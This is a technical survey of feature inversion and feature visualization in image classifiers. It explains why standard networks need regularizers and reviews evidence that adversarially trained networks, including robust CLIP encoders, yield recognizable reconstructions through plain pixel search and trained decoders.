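# Feature inversion and feature visualization without regularizers in adversarially trained networks

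## Background: reading images out of a network, and why standard networks need regularizers

Feature inversion and feature visualization turn the internal activity of an image-classifying neural network into pictures. In feature inversion, a researcher takes the numbers that a network computes for one photograph and searches for an image that produces the same numbers. In feature visualization, the researcher searches for an image that makes one chosen neuron respond as strongly as possible. Both techniques help show which information about an image a network keeps and which it discards. On an ordinary network, both searches tend to end in noise, or in a picture that barely differs from the starting image, unless the researcher adds regularizers, which are constraints that favour natural-looking images. Networks trained to withstand small worst-case changes to their input do not need regularizers,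 and since 2019 researchers have tried to work out what this difference reveals about the features such networks learn.

### The classifier and its representation

An image classifier takes in pixel values and outputs one score for each class in its training data. A deep classifier applies many layers in turn. The layers before the last form a feature extractor, a function $R$ that maps an image $x$ of $d$ pixel values to a vector $R(x)$ of $k$ activations, called the representation of the image. The last layer is a linear classifier, which multiplies $R(x)$ by a matrix of weights and adds a constant for each class. The results are the logits, which the softmax function normalizes into probabilities. Usually $k$ is far smaller than $d$. For example, *SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) examined ResNet-18, a small convolutional network that maps the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 image in three colours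 to a representation of 512 values.

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, describe what researchers want from such a vector. Each coordinate would correspond to something a person can recognize, the last layer would only have to weigh these features against each other, and two images with nearly identical representations would share their content. Ordinary networks do not fit that description. The best-known evidence is the adversarial example, an image changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough that the network misclassifies it.

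Ordinary training looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimize the average loss $L_\theta(x,y)$, a measure of how badly the prediction for image $x$ fits its label $y$. Adversarial training minimizes the average of the worst loss in the neighbourhood of each image:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} L_\theta(x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

For each training image, an attack first searches for the perturbation $\delta$ that raises the loss most, usually by taking several gradient steps on the pixels and pulling the result back within the permitted distance, the perturbation radius $\varepsilon$, after each one. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed image. The value of $\varepsilon$ means little without the norm and the pixel scale. The formula above uses the $\ell_2$ norm, which is the Euclidean length of the whole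 change. The $\ell_\infty$ norm, also common, is the largest change to any single value. Pixel values may run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 255. A robust network is one trained in this way, or by another method that gives it similar resistance to perturbations, and a standard network is one trained without any such method.

Engstrom and colleagues regard the choice of perturbations as a prior, an assumption about images or features that people build into a method. People overlook small changes to pixels, so training a network to be insensitive to them should push it towards features closer to the ones people use. This training somewhat reduces accuracy on unaltered images.

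### Two searches over pixels

Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes how the loss depends on each weight, can equally well compute how any activation depends on each pixel. A researcher can therefore freeze the weights and adjust the image by gradient descent. Feature inversion in its plain form solves

$$x_1' = x_1 + \arg\min_{\delta}\,\|R(x_1+\delta)-R(x_2)\|_2$$

Here $x_2$ is the target image, whose representation the search has to match, and $x_1$ is the source image, where the search starts. The source can be another photograph or random noise.

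Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, applied feature inversion to deep convolutional networks. They started each search from noise, so that the representation was its only information about the target, and repeated the search to obtain several reconstructions of the same target. A classifier that ignores lighting or position must map many different images to similar representations, so no exact inverse exists. They therefore measured success by the distance between representations rather than between images, and treated differences among the reconstructions as evidence of what the network ignores. Reconstructions of a flamingo photograph from the deepest layers of AlexNet, a convolutional classifier from 2012, showed several copies of the bird or its parts at different positions and scales.

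Activation maximization has no target image. It changes a starting image $x_0$ by gradient ascent so as to raise one coordinate of the representation:

$$x' = x_0 + \arg\max_{\delta}\, R(x_0+\delta)_i$$

The resulting picture is called a feature visualization when it is used to show what neuron $i$ responds to. The neuron can also be in an earlier layer, or in the last layer, where it represents a class. For class neurons, researchers usually maximize the logit. The probability is a worse choice because it also rises when the evidence for all the other classes falls, as Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert point out in *Feature Visualization* (2017).

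A simpler way to study a neuron is to find the photographs in a collection that excite it most. But as Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) point out in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, if a lawn mower neuron responds to a photograph of a lawn mower on a lawn, we can't tell from the photograph whether the grass contributes. If an image built from scratch to excite that neuron also contains grass, the network is more likely to be using the grass.

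Feature inversion differs from a model inversion attack, despite the similar names. Feature inversion tries to recover a particular image from its representation. In a model inversion attack, the attacker has a trained model and only the name of a class, such as one person in a face recognition system, and tries to reconstruct what the training images of that class look like. Because the attacker has no target image or representation, the attack is closer to activation maximization on a class score. Researchers do not always use the terms this way. Olah and colleagues, for example, use "model inversion" for searches that show which information a model keeps.

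### Why plain gradient descent fails on a standard network

Without constraints on the image, activation maximization on a standard network produces noisy patterns that vary from pixel to pixel. They strongly activate the neuron, but people cannot interpret them. Olah and colleagues report that carefully tuning the step size does not remove these patterns. If the ascent runs long enough, parts of what the neuron genuinely detects also appear, but the noise still dominates the image.

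Part of the explanation is that the objective has far too many solutions. In ResNet-18, the search can vary 150,528 pixel values but has only 512 activations to match. At any image, the pixels can therefore move in at least 150,016 independent directions without changing the representation, to first order. Very few of the images that satisfy the objective look like photographs, and nothing in the objective favors those few. Training does not help either, because it used only natural images. *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2015) describes classifiers as essentially "unspecified" outside that domain.

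The search has many possible solutions, and the one it reaches depends on the gradient. If every pixel value moves by a small amount $\eta$ in whichever direction raises the activation, the activation rises, to first order, by $\eta$ times the sum of the absolute gradients over all 150,528 values. Because the sum has so many terms, the activation can rise a lot even though no single pixel changes visibly. Adversarial examples exploit the same effect. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, add that a standard network's gradient often has its large components in high-frequency directions, whereas natural images consist mostly of low frequencies. Each step of the ascent then adds mostly high-frequency content.

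The architecture of convolutional networks makes this worse. These networks shrink the image as it passes through the layers, either by moving their filters several pixels at a time (strided convolution) or by summarizing small blocks of values (pooling). As a result, some pixels feed into more of the later activations than their neighbours do and receive larger gradients in the backward pass. Olah and colleagues show that each strided convolution or pooling layer leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. They consider these patterns an important part of the explanation for the noise, but write that they do not fully understand why it forms.

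The same sensitivity explains why the result so often looks like the starting point. If a faint, fine-grained change is enough to reach the goal, the search can stop before the image has changed much. Engstrom and colleagues demonstrated this with pairs of photographs and a standard ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, trained on a version of the ImageNet photograph collection with nine broad classes. They changed one photograph, the source, until its representation nearly matched the other's, and it still looked almost the same. Even when they allowed only small changes to the source, the search consistently came close to the target representation. Starting from noise gives no better picture. When Mahendran and Vedaldi greatly weakened their constraints, they obtained very accurate matches with "barely any resemblance to a natural image".

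### Regularizers and what they assume

A regularizer is anything that a researcher adds to the image search to favour natural-looking results: a penalty, a transformation, or a restriction on the images that the search may consider. Almost every well-known paper on feature visualization before 2019 contributed one. Mahendran and Vedaldi used two penalties. Leaving out a scaling factor, they minimized

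$$\frac{\|R(x)-R(x_2)\|_2^2}{\|R(x_2)\|_2^2} + \lambda_\alpha \|x\|_\alpha^\alpha + \lambda_V \sum_{i,j}\Big((x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j})^2+(x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j})^2\Big)^{\beta/2}$$

where $R$ can stand for any layer of the network. The norm penalty, with $\alpha = 6$, grows steeply for extreme pixel values and so assumes that intensities stay within the ordinary range of a photograph. The last term is the total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. It assumes that an image consists mainly of even patches. With $\beta = 1$ the reconstructions had isolated spikes, an artefact of the subsampling inside the network; with $\beta = 2$ the spikes disappeared but the edges washed out. Blurring the image after each step has a similar effect, since, as Olah and colleagues note, it amounts to a penalty that increases with frequency. Neither method can distinguish an edge that belongs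 to the feature from noise.

Random transformations rely on another assumption, that a genuine feature survives a small movement of the image. Before each gradient step, the program shifts the image by a few random pixels (jitter) and may also rotate or rescale it. A pattern that depends on exact alignment with the grid of filters loses its effect once the image shifts, so successive steps do not reinforce it. An eye or a patch of fur still excites the neuron after the shift. Mahendran and Vedaldi used jitter in their 2015 paper and found that it gave crisper images, especially in activation maximization.

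Olah and colleagues also changed the variables of the search. They adjusted the image's Fourier coefficients, which are the strengths of the coarse and fine wave patterns that add up to the image, and scaled them so that all frequencies carry equal energy. They also decorrelated the colours, using colour correlations measured in the training set. These changes affect which direction is steepest, and therefore which of the many solutions the search finds, but not which images satisfy the objective best. Olah and colleagues therefore doubt whether such changes are regularizers in the strict sense. This section counts them as regularizers in a broad sense because they bring the statistics of photographs into the search.

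Nguyen and colleagues replaced such hand-made rules with a learned image generator, a network $G$ that turns a code $y$ into a picture. The generator had learned to reconstruct photographs from a late layer of CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet. Its training required the output to be close to the original photograph both in pixels and in features, and to look real enough that a competing network could not tell it from a photograph. To visualize neuron $h$ of a classifier with activations $\Phi$, they searched over codes instead of pixels:

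$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y}\,\big(\Phi_h(G(y)) - \lambda\|y\|\big)$$

with $\lambda = 0.005$, and they clipped each coordinate of the code to a range derived from real images. The search can now reach only those images that the generator is able to produce, so the method assumes that whatever excites the neuron resembles an ImageNet photograph. The pictures were the most realistic of their time by the researchers' own judgement. They were best for CaffeNet itself and deteriorated as the architecture of the visualized network moved away from it, first for GoogLeNet and more so for a 50-layer ResNet.

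A convolutional generator can supply a prior even without training on photographs, because its structure produces coherent shapes more readily than noise. Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017), in *Deep Image Prior*, represented the image as the output of a convolutional network with random initial weights and a fixed random input, and adjusted the weights until the output had the required representation. For the late layers of AlexNet, where total variation still left noise, the reconstructions were often interpretable. They were also more informative than those of a decoder, a network trained to map representations back to images, whose output tended towards an average picture.

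Researchers still use these techniques on standard networks. Three papers from 2025 do not add up to a survey of the field, but they have independent aims and arrive at much the same procedure:

- Zhu and Cangelosi visualized neurons in three convolutional networks and in a vision transformer, an architecture that processes an image as a sequence of patches. They searched over Fourier coefficients for 1,000 steps, with random jitter, scaling and rotation.
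- Flovik maximized features that a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that re-expresses activations through a few active units, had found in ResNet-18. The objective included a penalty on the squared norm of the image and one on total variation, and every step also involved padding, shifts of up to 8 pixels, scaling and rotation.
- Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, looked for images that match a direction in the activations of a ResNet-50, such as the direction for "car". They state that the plain search often produces high-frequency artefacts, and they took over the random transformations of Olah and colleagues to suppress them.

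### The objection to regularized pictures

An image made with a regularizer combines what the network encodes with what the regularizer adds, and a viewer can't tell the two apart from the image alone. This is Engstrom and colleagues' main argument against regularizers. Olah and colleagues had already acknowledged the problem for learned generators, which produce the most photorealistic results. They arrange the methods on a scale from unconstrained search to search through real photographs, with the risk of misleading correlations increasing as the constraint gets stronger.

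Mahendran and Vedaldi measured the size of this effect, expressing the remaining mismatch as a percentage of the typical distance between the representations of different photographs. Going from the weakest total variation penalty to one a hundred times stronger raised the mismatch from 10.5% to 15.5% for AlexNet's penultimate activations and from 5.3% to 8.5% for its logits. In both cases they chose the stronger penalty because the images were easier to interpret, and they say they preferred choosing by eye to choosing by the error. Nguyen and colleagues also selected the settings that gave the best-looking images, and they found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a neuron and how recognizable it was. Such images are therefore recognizable partly because researchers chose settings that made them so, which makes recognizability a poor measure of the network.

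Regularizers have a reasonable defence. Mahendran and Vedaldi argue that people apply these networks to natural images, so their behaviour on other inputs matters less, and that the regularizer only restores low-level detail that the classifier doesn't need. Nguyen and colleagues maintain that the overall layout of the objects in their pictures comes from the classifier, not the generator. This defence works well when the question is which natural images a network treats as equivalent, but it is much weaker when the question is how much of an image the representation contains, because the representation had lost any detail that the regularizer had to restore.

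The noisy patterns found by an unconstrained search do excite the neuron, so they show something real about what the network responds to, and a regularizer hides this. Engstrom and colleagues proposed building the assumption about images into the network's training instead, and searching over pixels without a regularizer.

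## Inverting representations by gradient descent on pixels

If training can supply the assumption about images that a regularizer would otherwise add to the search, then the same search without a regularizer should fail on a standard network and work on a robust one. Engstrom and colleagues made this comparison in 2019, and several later papers have adopted their procedure. They had already shown that two images with different content can have nearly the same representation in a standard network, so closeness in that representation does not guarantee that people will see the images as similar.

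The remaining experiments ask whether such pairs are as easy to construct for a robust network.

### Two networks and one search

The standard and robust networks are both ResNet-50s, which map 150,528 pixel values to a representation of 2,048 activations. Engstrom and colleagues compared them on the full ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and on Restricted ImageNet, which supplied most of their pictures. Restricted ImageNet groups part of ImageNet into nine kinds of animal: dogs, cats, frogs, turtles, birds, primates, fish, crabs and insects.

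Adversarial training used the $\ell_2$ norm and a perturbation radius of 3, with pixel values from 0 to 1. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over the image, changes each value by about 0.008, or two of the 255 brightness increments in an ordinary image file. During training, the attack took seven steps of size 0.5 on each image. The table below reports accuracies under a 20-step attack with the same radius. A 100-step attack gave similar accuracies.

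| Dataset | Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | standard | 98.01% | 4.74% |
| Restricted ImageNet | robust | 92.39% | 81.91% |
| ImageNet | standard | 76.13% | 0.13% |
| ImageNet | robust | 57.90% | 35.16% |

Robust training lowered ordinary accuracy by about 6 percentage points on the nine classes and 18 on the full dataset. The robust network's representations invert better even though it is the worse classifier, so the better inversions can't be a side effect of better classification.

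The search took 10,000 steps of size 1. The bound of 1,000 on the distance between the result and the source had no effect, because two colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, with values from 0 to 1, differ by at most $\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx 388$. The search used no smoothness penalty, jitter or learned generator.

### Starting from photographs and from noise

In the basic test, Engstrom and colleagues drew target and source photographs at random from the test set. They started from several different sources and adjusted the pixels of each to match the target's representation. On the robust network, the results resembled the target in its high-level features regardless of the source, though they were not exact copies. On the standard network, the results often looked more like the source than the target. They found the same difference on the full ImageNet dataset.

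A search that starts from a photograph has to remove one object as well as produce another, while a search that starts from Gaussian noise has no object to remove. Starting from noise still produced images that resembled their targets on the robust network, but no meaningful images on the standard network. The source photograph therefore does not explain the standard network's failure.

A small calculation shows how the same search can have such different outcomes. It is an illustration, not a model of a ResNet. Let an image consist of two values, $(p, q)$, where $p$ stands for content that a person notices and $q$ for a faint pattern, and let the representation be a single number. A network of the standard kind computes $R = p + 50q$, and one of the robust kind computes $R = p + 0.02q$. The source is $(0,0)$ and the target is $(3,0)$, for which both networks compute $R = 3$. Gradient descent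 on the squared mismatch moves the image in proportion to the weights and stops when $R$ reaches 3:

$$\frac{3}{1+50^2}\,(1,\;50)\approx(0.001,\;0.06) \qquad\qquad \frac{3}{1+0.02^2}\,(1,\;0.02)\approx(3.00,\;0.06)$$

The left-hand result comes from the weight of 50. Its representation matches the target's perfectly, but the result itself is still almost identical to the source, because a tiny change in $q$ was enough. With the weight of 0.02, changing $q$ has almost no effect, so the search has to change $p$, which recovers the target.

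The search is only partly successful when the target is $(3,2)$. The network with the weight of 0.02 now computes 3.04, and the search returns about $(3.04, 0.06)$, which is nearly right for $p$ but loses the 2. The network with the weight of 50 computes 103, and the search returns about $(0.04, 2.06)$, which is nearly right for the 2 but loses the 3. Each search fails to recover the value that its network is less sensitive to. A robust network's inversions look good to people because the network is sensitive to roughly the features that people notice, which is what Engstrom and colleagues expected the training to achieve.

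The choice of source matters for the same reason. If the search on the network with the weight of 0.02 starts from $(0,5)$ and aims at $(3,0)$, it ends near $(2.90, 5.06)$. The value of $p$ comes from the target, but the value of $q$ is left over from the source. A single reconstruction can thus contain details that the representation never determined, and a viewer cannot tell which they are. Repeating the search from different sources, as Mahendran and Vedaldi did, helps here too, because only the features on which the reconstructions agree can be due to the representation.

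### How far the image has to move

In the two-pixel example, the distance between source and result already separates the networks: 0.06 against 3. Engstrom and colleagues measured the same thing on real networks. They repeated the search with a limit $r$ on how far the image could move from its source, and recorded the mismatch that remained as a fraction of the length of the target's representation:

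$$\min_{\|\delta\|_2\le r}\;\frac{\|R(x_1+\delta)-R(x_2)\|_2}{\|R(x_2)\|_2}$$

Small changes were again enough to match the target closely on the standard network, but on the robust network the search could not do so until $r$ was much larger than 3, the radius used in adversarial training.

Adversarial training penalizes errors only within a distance of 3 from the training images, so a network could satisfy it and still react sharply to a change of length 4 or 5. The measured curve rules that out for these searches. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that a similar representation may require similar content, and that the good inversions are not just a product of local robustness around the training images.

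That conclusion goes somewhat further than the test. The curve shows the best match that gradient descent found, so the true minimum could be lower. The test also examines only the neighbourhood of particular source photographs. Pixel values still far outnumber activations, so many images generally share each representation, and they need not all look alike. In the two-pixel example, $(2.9, 5)$ and $(3, 0)$ have exactly the same representation under the weight of 0.02, though $q$ differs by 5. The experiment does establish that small, hard-to-see changes, which were the whole problem on the standard network, no longer suffice to produce a match.

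With a robust network, salient features of the target appeared in the image even when a tight limit kept it so close to its source that the match remained poor. Similarly, in the example with $r = 1$ and the network with the weight of 0.02, two thirds of the mismatch remains, but the image has moved to about $(1.00, 0.02)$, a third of the way to the target in almost exactly the right direction.

### Unfamiliar targets and images in between

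To test how general a robust network's features are, Engstrom and colleagues inverted images from outside the training data. Some came from ImageNet classes that the network had not been trained on, and others were structured random patterns that show no object. Reconstructions that started from Gaussian noise consistently resembled both kinds of target, which suggests that the search does not simply retrieve the nearest typical dog or bird stored in the network.

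The random patterns are a stronger test than photographs from new classes, which still share textures, outlines and lighting with the animals in the training set. No one could recover an abstract pattern from a network that could represent only its nine kinds of animal. The patterns also show an advantage over learned image generators, which may make an unusual target look more like an ordinary photograph. The plain search uses no generator, so the resemblance to the pattern must come from the robust network and the descent.

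For interpolation, Engstrom and colleagues chose points on the straight line between two representations and inverted those:

$$x_\lambda = \arg\min_x \big\|\,\lambda R(x_1) + (1-\lambda)R(x_2) - R(x)\,\big\|_2$$

Here $\lambda$ increases in equal steps from 0 ($x_2$) to 1 ($x_1$). Averaging the pixels of two photographs produces a double exposure in which both objects are faintly visible. The images from the robust network changed plausibly from one photograph to the other, without this effect. The images from the standard network looked much like pixel averages, as expected, because the search started from those averages and barely moved away from them.

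Interpolation goes beyond the earlier tests because no photograph corresponds to the intermediate vectors. The search has no original to recover there, so a coherent picture suggests that the region between two representations is also orderly. Generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce images from codes, can interpolate only between images the generator can produce, whereas this procedure accepts any two photographs. Networks whose architecture makes them exactly invertible do not give meaningful interpolations, according to earlier work that Engstrom and colleagues cite, so being able to compute an image from its representation is not enough to produce the orderly behaviour seen here. However, there are no correct intermediate images to compare the results with, and we can only judge by eye whether they are plausible.

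### The missing score

Little of this evidence measures how closely the reconstructions resemble their target images. The test with limited movement yields numbers, but they measure distance between representations, and everything else consists of pictures. Engstrom and colleagues chose the photographs at random, which guards against hand-picked successes, but they reported neither a reconstruction score, such as pixel error, nor a failure rate. The pictures can show a difference as large as that between a recognizable dog and the unchanged source photograph, but not how much of the target's colour, position or background survives on average, or whether a radius of 2 would do better than 3. Researchers who trained decoders later measured reconstruction quality.

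*Interpretable Computer Vision Models through Adversarial Training* (2023), a small replication, raises a related objection that visual resemblance does not prove the original and inverted images are close in feature space. It therefore also measures the $\ell_2$ distance between 192-feature vectors computed on the two images, and uses it to decide which model's inversion is closer. This distance is useful only if the features come from a representation other than the one the search matched, because a standard network also scores well in the matched representation.

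### Inversion on image-text encoders

The 2019 experiments used one architecture, one norm and one radius. The most thorough repetition since then concerns CLIP, a model with an image encoder and a text encoder, trained so that a picture and its caption receive similar vectors, called embeddings. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, started from existing CLIP models and made the image encoder robust in only two passes through ImageNet. Their perturbations were bounded in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, by 4/255 per pixel value. One of their two methods, FARE, uses no labels. For each photograph $x$ it minimizes

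$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\|\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)-\phi(x+\delta)\|_2^2$$

where $\phi_{\text{orig}}$ is the original encoder and $\phi$ the one in training. The new encoder has to give every perturbed photograph the embedding that the old encoder gave the unperturbed one. The other method, TeCoA, trains the encoder to match perturbed photographs with the names of their classes.

For the inversions, Croce and colleagues used ConvNeXt-B, a recent convolutional architecture whose embedding has 640 values. They started from a uniformly grey image with a little noise and took 500 steps of a projected gradient method with an adaptive step size, maximizing the cosine similarity between the image's embedding and the target embedding. They kept the image within an $\ell_2$ distance of 100 from its starting point, and they write that this limit acts as a regularizer. An image with values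 from 0 to 1 can lie up to 194 away from mid-grey, so this limit can constrain the search, unlike the bound of 1,000 in the 2019 experiments. The search is therefore not strictly free of regularizers. But the limit restricts only the overall contrast and still allows noise, which the standard encoder produced under the same limit.

Inverting the robust encoders recovered the subjects, colours and layout of the original images, including small details such as lettering. Images from the TeCoA encoders were slightly sharper than those from the FARE encoders. Different random starts produced images that differed mainly by small shifts or a left-right flip, so the embedding apparently determines what is in the picture more precisely than where it is or which way it faces. The encoders were far from perfectly robust. When ImageNet photographs were classified by comparing their embeddings with those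 of class names, the ConvNeXt encoder trained with FARE was right for 62.6% of unaltered images, compared with 71.8% for the original encoder. At the full attack strength of 4/255, its accuracy was 23.4%, compared with zero for the original encoder.

Croce and colleagues reconstructed 100 photographs of everyday scenes from MS-COCO with each of five encoders, then used all five to measure the cosine similarity between each original and its reconstruction. Reconstructions scored between 0.99 and 1.00 when measured with the encoder that produced them. This was true even of standard CLIP's, which looked like noise, so the search had met its objective and more steps would not have improved the picture. Comparisons across model families are more informative. Under DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels, standard CLIP's reconstructions averaged 0.07, and those of the two robust CLIP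 encoders averaged 0.43 and 0.49. Under standard CLIP, reconstructions from standard DINO scored 0.26 and those from robust DINO 0.52. The gap was smaller under CLIP trained with TeCoA, at 0.66 for standard DINO and 0.82 for robust DINO.

FARE also allows an unusually close comparison because it trains the robust encoder to reproduce the original encoder's embeddings. The two should therefore produce similar vectors on ordinary photographs, though the loss of nine percentage points in classification shows that they are not identical. Yet inverting one encoder yields lettering, while inverting the other yields noise. This suggests that much of the difference lies in how the encoders respond to the non-photographic images that every search must pass through, rather than in what they record about the photograph itself. The two-pixel networks differ in a similar way. Both compute the same number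 for the target $(3,0)$, and only their response to changes in $q$ determines whether the search finds it.

The same paper also qualifies Engstrom and colleagues' opening argument from image pairs. On NIGHTS, a dataset in which people judged which of two images was more similar to a third, the standard ConvNeXt version of CLIP agreed with them in 87.2% of cases, compared with 90.6% and 92.3% for the robust versions (FARE and TeCoA, respectively). Distances in a standard encoder therefore match human judgement quite well on ordinary images, but they stop matching it on images optimized to exploit them.

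Because CLIP places text in the same space as images, Croce and colleagues could also search for an image that matches a written prompt. The standard encoder again gave mostly noise, while the robust ones gave recognizable subjects, though less realistic than when the target was a photograph. They suggest that text embeddings are harder targets because they occupy a somewhat separate region of the space from image embeddings. Averaging the embedding over 32 randomly altered views of the image made even standard CLIP produce meaningful pictures, but the robust encoders still did better, with much less high-frequency noise. The researchers kept the plain search for their main results because the averaged embedding is not the one the model uses in practice, the same kind of objection made earlier to regularizers.

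*Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) tries to recover words from the embeddings produced by CLIP's text encoder. The search differs from one over pixels because text consists of separate symbols, but robust encoders again gave better reconstructions, on every measure. For ViT-L/14, a widely used CLIP model, the score for recovered words rose from 34.4 to 46.4. Reconstructions from robust models also generally improved with model size, while those from standard models did not improve with every increase in size. Standard text encoders already allowed partial recovery, so the contrast is smaller than that between a recognizable photograph and noise.

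### Vision transformers and other architectures

Inversions of vision transformers have been less clean. Croce and colleagues made DINO robust with FARE, and its inversions showed the features of the original image but often broke up into squares, which they attribute to the transformer's large patches. Inverting standard DINO gave only noise, so robustness clearly helped here too. Neither DINO's original training nor FARE uses labels, so the effect does not depend on learning to classify images.

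*Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (2026) also reports inversions of transformers, comparing DeiT-S, a small standard design, with a version that selects which patches to process. Reconstructions from the selective version had clearer object structure. However, the inversions used the method of *Deep Image Prior*, whose untrained generator already tends to produce coherent shapes. The comparison can still be fair because both models were inverted this way, but it does not show that plain gradient descent on pixels would work on either.

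Jones, Springer and colleagues, in *If You've Trained One You've Trained Them All*, used inversion to compare what different architectures respond to. They argue that the usual measures overestimate the similarity between two networks, partly because features that occur together within an image are correlated. An inverted image lets them analyse only the features that a network uses. By this measure, different architectures were much less alike than commonly believed, and their similarity rose with robustness. If robust networks converge in this way, findings on one robust ResNet-50 are more likely to carry over to other robust architectures than findings on one standard network are to other standard ones. The transformer's square artefacts show that the convergence is incomplete.

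### Images that a robust network does not give back

In a study of adversarial training, *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) found targets on which the method fails even though the network is robust. They trained 60 networks of the same architecture on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using six training methods with ten random seeds each. They called a training image learnable if all 60 networks classified it correctly under attack, and unlearnable if none did. For ResNet-18, with perturbations of up to 8/255 per value, 21,899 of the 50,000 training images were learnable and 5,217 were unlearnable.

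Lee and Chung then inverted a robust ResNet-18, starting from uniform noise and running 5,000 steps of the Adam optimizer with no constraint except the valid pixel range. The reconstructions of learnable images had clear shapes, while those of unlearnable images were noise or distorted fragments. They interpret this as a sign that the network extracts no coherent features from unlearnable images. They also show that whether an image is learnable depends on the network and the strength of the attack as well as the image. MobileNet-V2, a small architecture, had 8,979 unlearnable images, while the much larger WRN-34-10 had only 1,559. For ResNet-18, the number fell to 38 when the perturbations were limited to 2/255.

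This is hard to reconcile with the 2019 results. The robust ImageNet network of Engstrom and colleagues classified barely a third of the test images correctly under attack, yet inverting its representations produced recognizable versions of randomly chosen targets and even of random patterns, which have no correct class. A good inversion therefore does not generally require correct classification under attack. The choice of targets may partly explain the discrepancy. Lee and Chung matched the representations of images that an attack had already perturbed. On unlearnable images such an attack succeeds by definition, so those representations may no longer reflect the visible content. They also show only a few examples and give no reconstruction score. Inverting the same images without the attack would show whether the poor inversions come from the attack or from the images being unlearnable.

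## Inverting representations with trained decoders

Pixel search could produce better inversions from a robust network because the network's representation keeps more of the image, or only because its gradients lead the search to a better result. Engstrom and colleagues could not separate these explanations because their method follows gradients throughout.

A trained decoder can invert a classifier's representations without a search guided by the classifier's gradients. The researcher freezes the classifier, computes its representations of a large set of photographs, and trains a second network to map each representation back to its photograph. This decoder then reconstructs a new image from its representation in a single pass. If the robust network's representations still give better reconstructions than a standard network's, its advantage can't come only from how its gradients guide a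 search.

The two-pixel example from the previous section shows why some advantage might remain. Suppose that the faint pattern $q$ never exceeds 0.01 in real photographs, and that a decoder has learned to ignore it and use $R$ itself as the estimate of the visible content $p$. For the target $(3, 0.01)$, the network with the weight of 50 computes 3.5 and the network with the weight of 0.02 computes 3.0002, so the decoder's estimates of $p$ are off by 0.5 and 0.0002. On the network with the weight of 50, the decoder does far better than the pixel search because it has learned what photographs are like, but the faint pattern still distorts its input, $R$.

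### Reconstructing images from logits

In *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021) built such a decoder for the logits of ImageNet classifiers. They adapted BigGAN, a generative adversarial network that normally produces an image from a class label, to take all 1,000 logits instead. The logits set the scale and shift of every channel inside the generator. The generator also receives 120 random numbers, so it can produce many different images from the same logits. The images were only 64 by 64 pixels, so these experiments cannot show whether the logits preserve fine detail.

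A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell real photographs from generated ones, while the generator learns to fool it. For an image $x$ and logits $z$, the discriminator computes the score

$$D(x,z) = (w_1 + W_2 z)^\top\,\Psi(x)$$

where $\Psi(x)$ is a vector of features that it extracts from the image, and $w_1$ and $W_2$ are learned weights. The part with $w_1$ measures whether the image looks natural, and the part with $W_2 z$ measures whether it fits the logits. This score is the only training signal. No gradient passes through the classifier even while the decoder is learning, which makes the experiment a clean test of whether gradients explain everything.

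The classifiers were a robust ResNet-152, a standard ResNet-152 and a standard Inception-V3, another convolutional architecture. Teterwak and colleagues describe the robust network as adversarially trained, and cite Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, as its origin. But the main method of that paper is an alternative to adversarial training. It measures how far the loss $\ell$ can depart from its linear approximation near a training image:

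$$\gamma(\varepsilon,x)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\left|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)-\delta^\top\nabla_x\ell(x)\right|$$

A perturbation can raise the loss by at most $\gamma$ plus the change that the gradient predicts. The training therefore penalizes both $\gamma$ and the predicted change at the point where the approximation is worst. Qin and colleagues also trained ResNet-152s by ordinary adversarial training. With perturbations of up to 4/255 per pixel value, the penalty gave 72.7% accuracy on unaltered images and 47.0% under attack, compared with 69.2% and 39.7% for adversarial training. Both kinds of network are robust in the sense used here, and Teterwak and colleagues do not specify which they used. However, Qin and colleagues also replaced the usual activation function with a smoother one, so the two ResNet-152s may differ in more than their robustness.

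For each of 64 photographs, four people saw two reconstructions and chose the one closer to the original. They preferred the robust ResNet-152 to the standard one in 76.5% of comparisons. Four people are a small group, but with 256 judgements this is well beyond chance. They preferred the standard ResNet-152 to Inception-V3 in 52.7% of comparisons, which could be due to chance.

The robust network also scored better on LPIPS, which compares two images by the distance between their features in a separate network. The robust network's average was 0.314, compared with 0.376 for the standard ResNet-152 and 0.388 for Inception-V3, where lower values mean closer images. LPIPS is less reliable for comparing decoders trained with different losses. On the same robust logits, people preferred the new decoder to DeePSiM, a 2016 decoder by Dosovitskiy and Brox, in 87.5% of cases, yet DeePSiM had a slightly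 better LPIPS score of 0.309. Teterwak and colleagues attribute this to DeePSiM's training loss, which is very similar to LPIPS.

### What the logits keep and lose

Reconstructions from all three classifiers generally kept colours, textures and backgrounds, even though the vector is only used to choose a class. They did not reliably keep left-right orientation, exact positions, background details or the number of objects. In one hockey scene, the number of players changed. Teterwak and colleagues suggest that orientation and position are lost because classifiers train on mirrored and shifted copies of each photograph. Croce and colleagues later saw the same left-right flips and small shifts in pixel searches on CLIP, so these changes also occur without a decoder.

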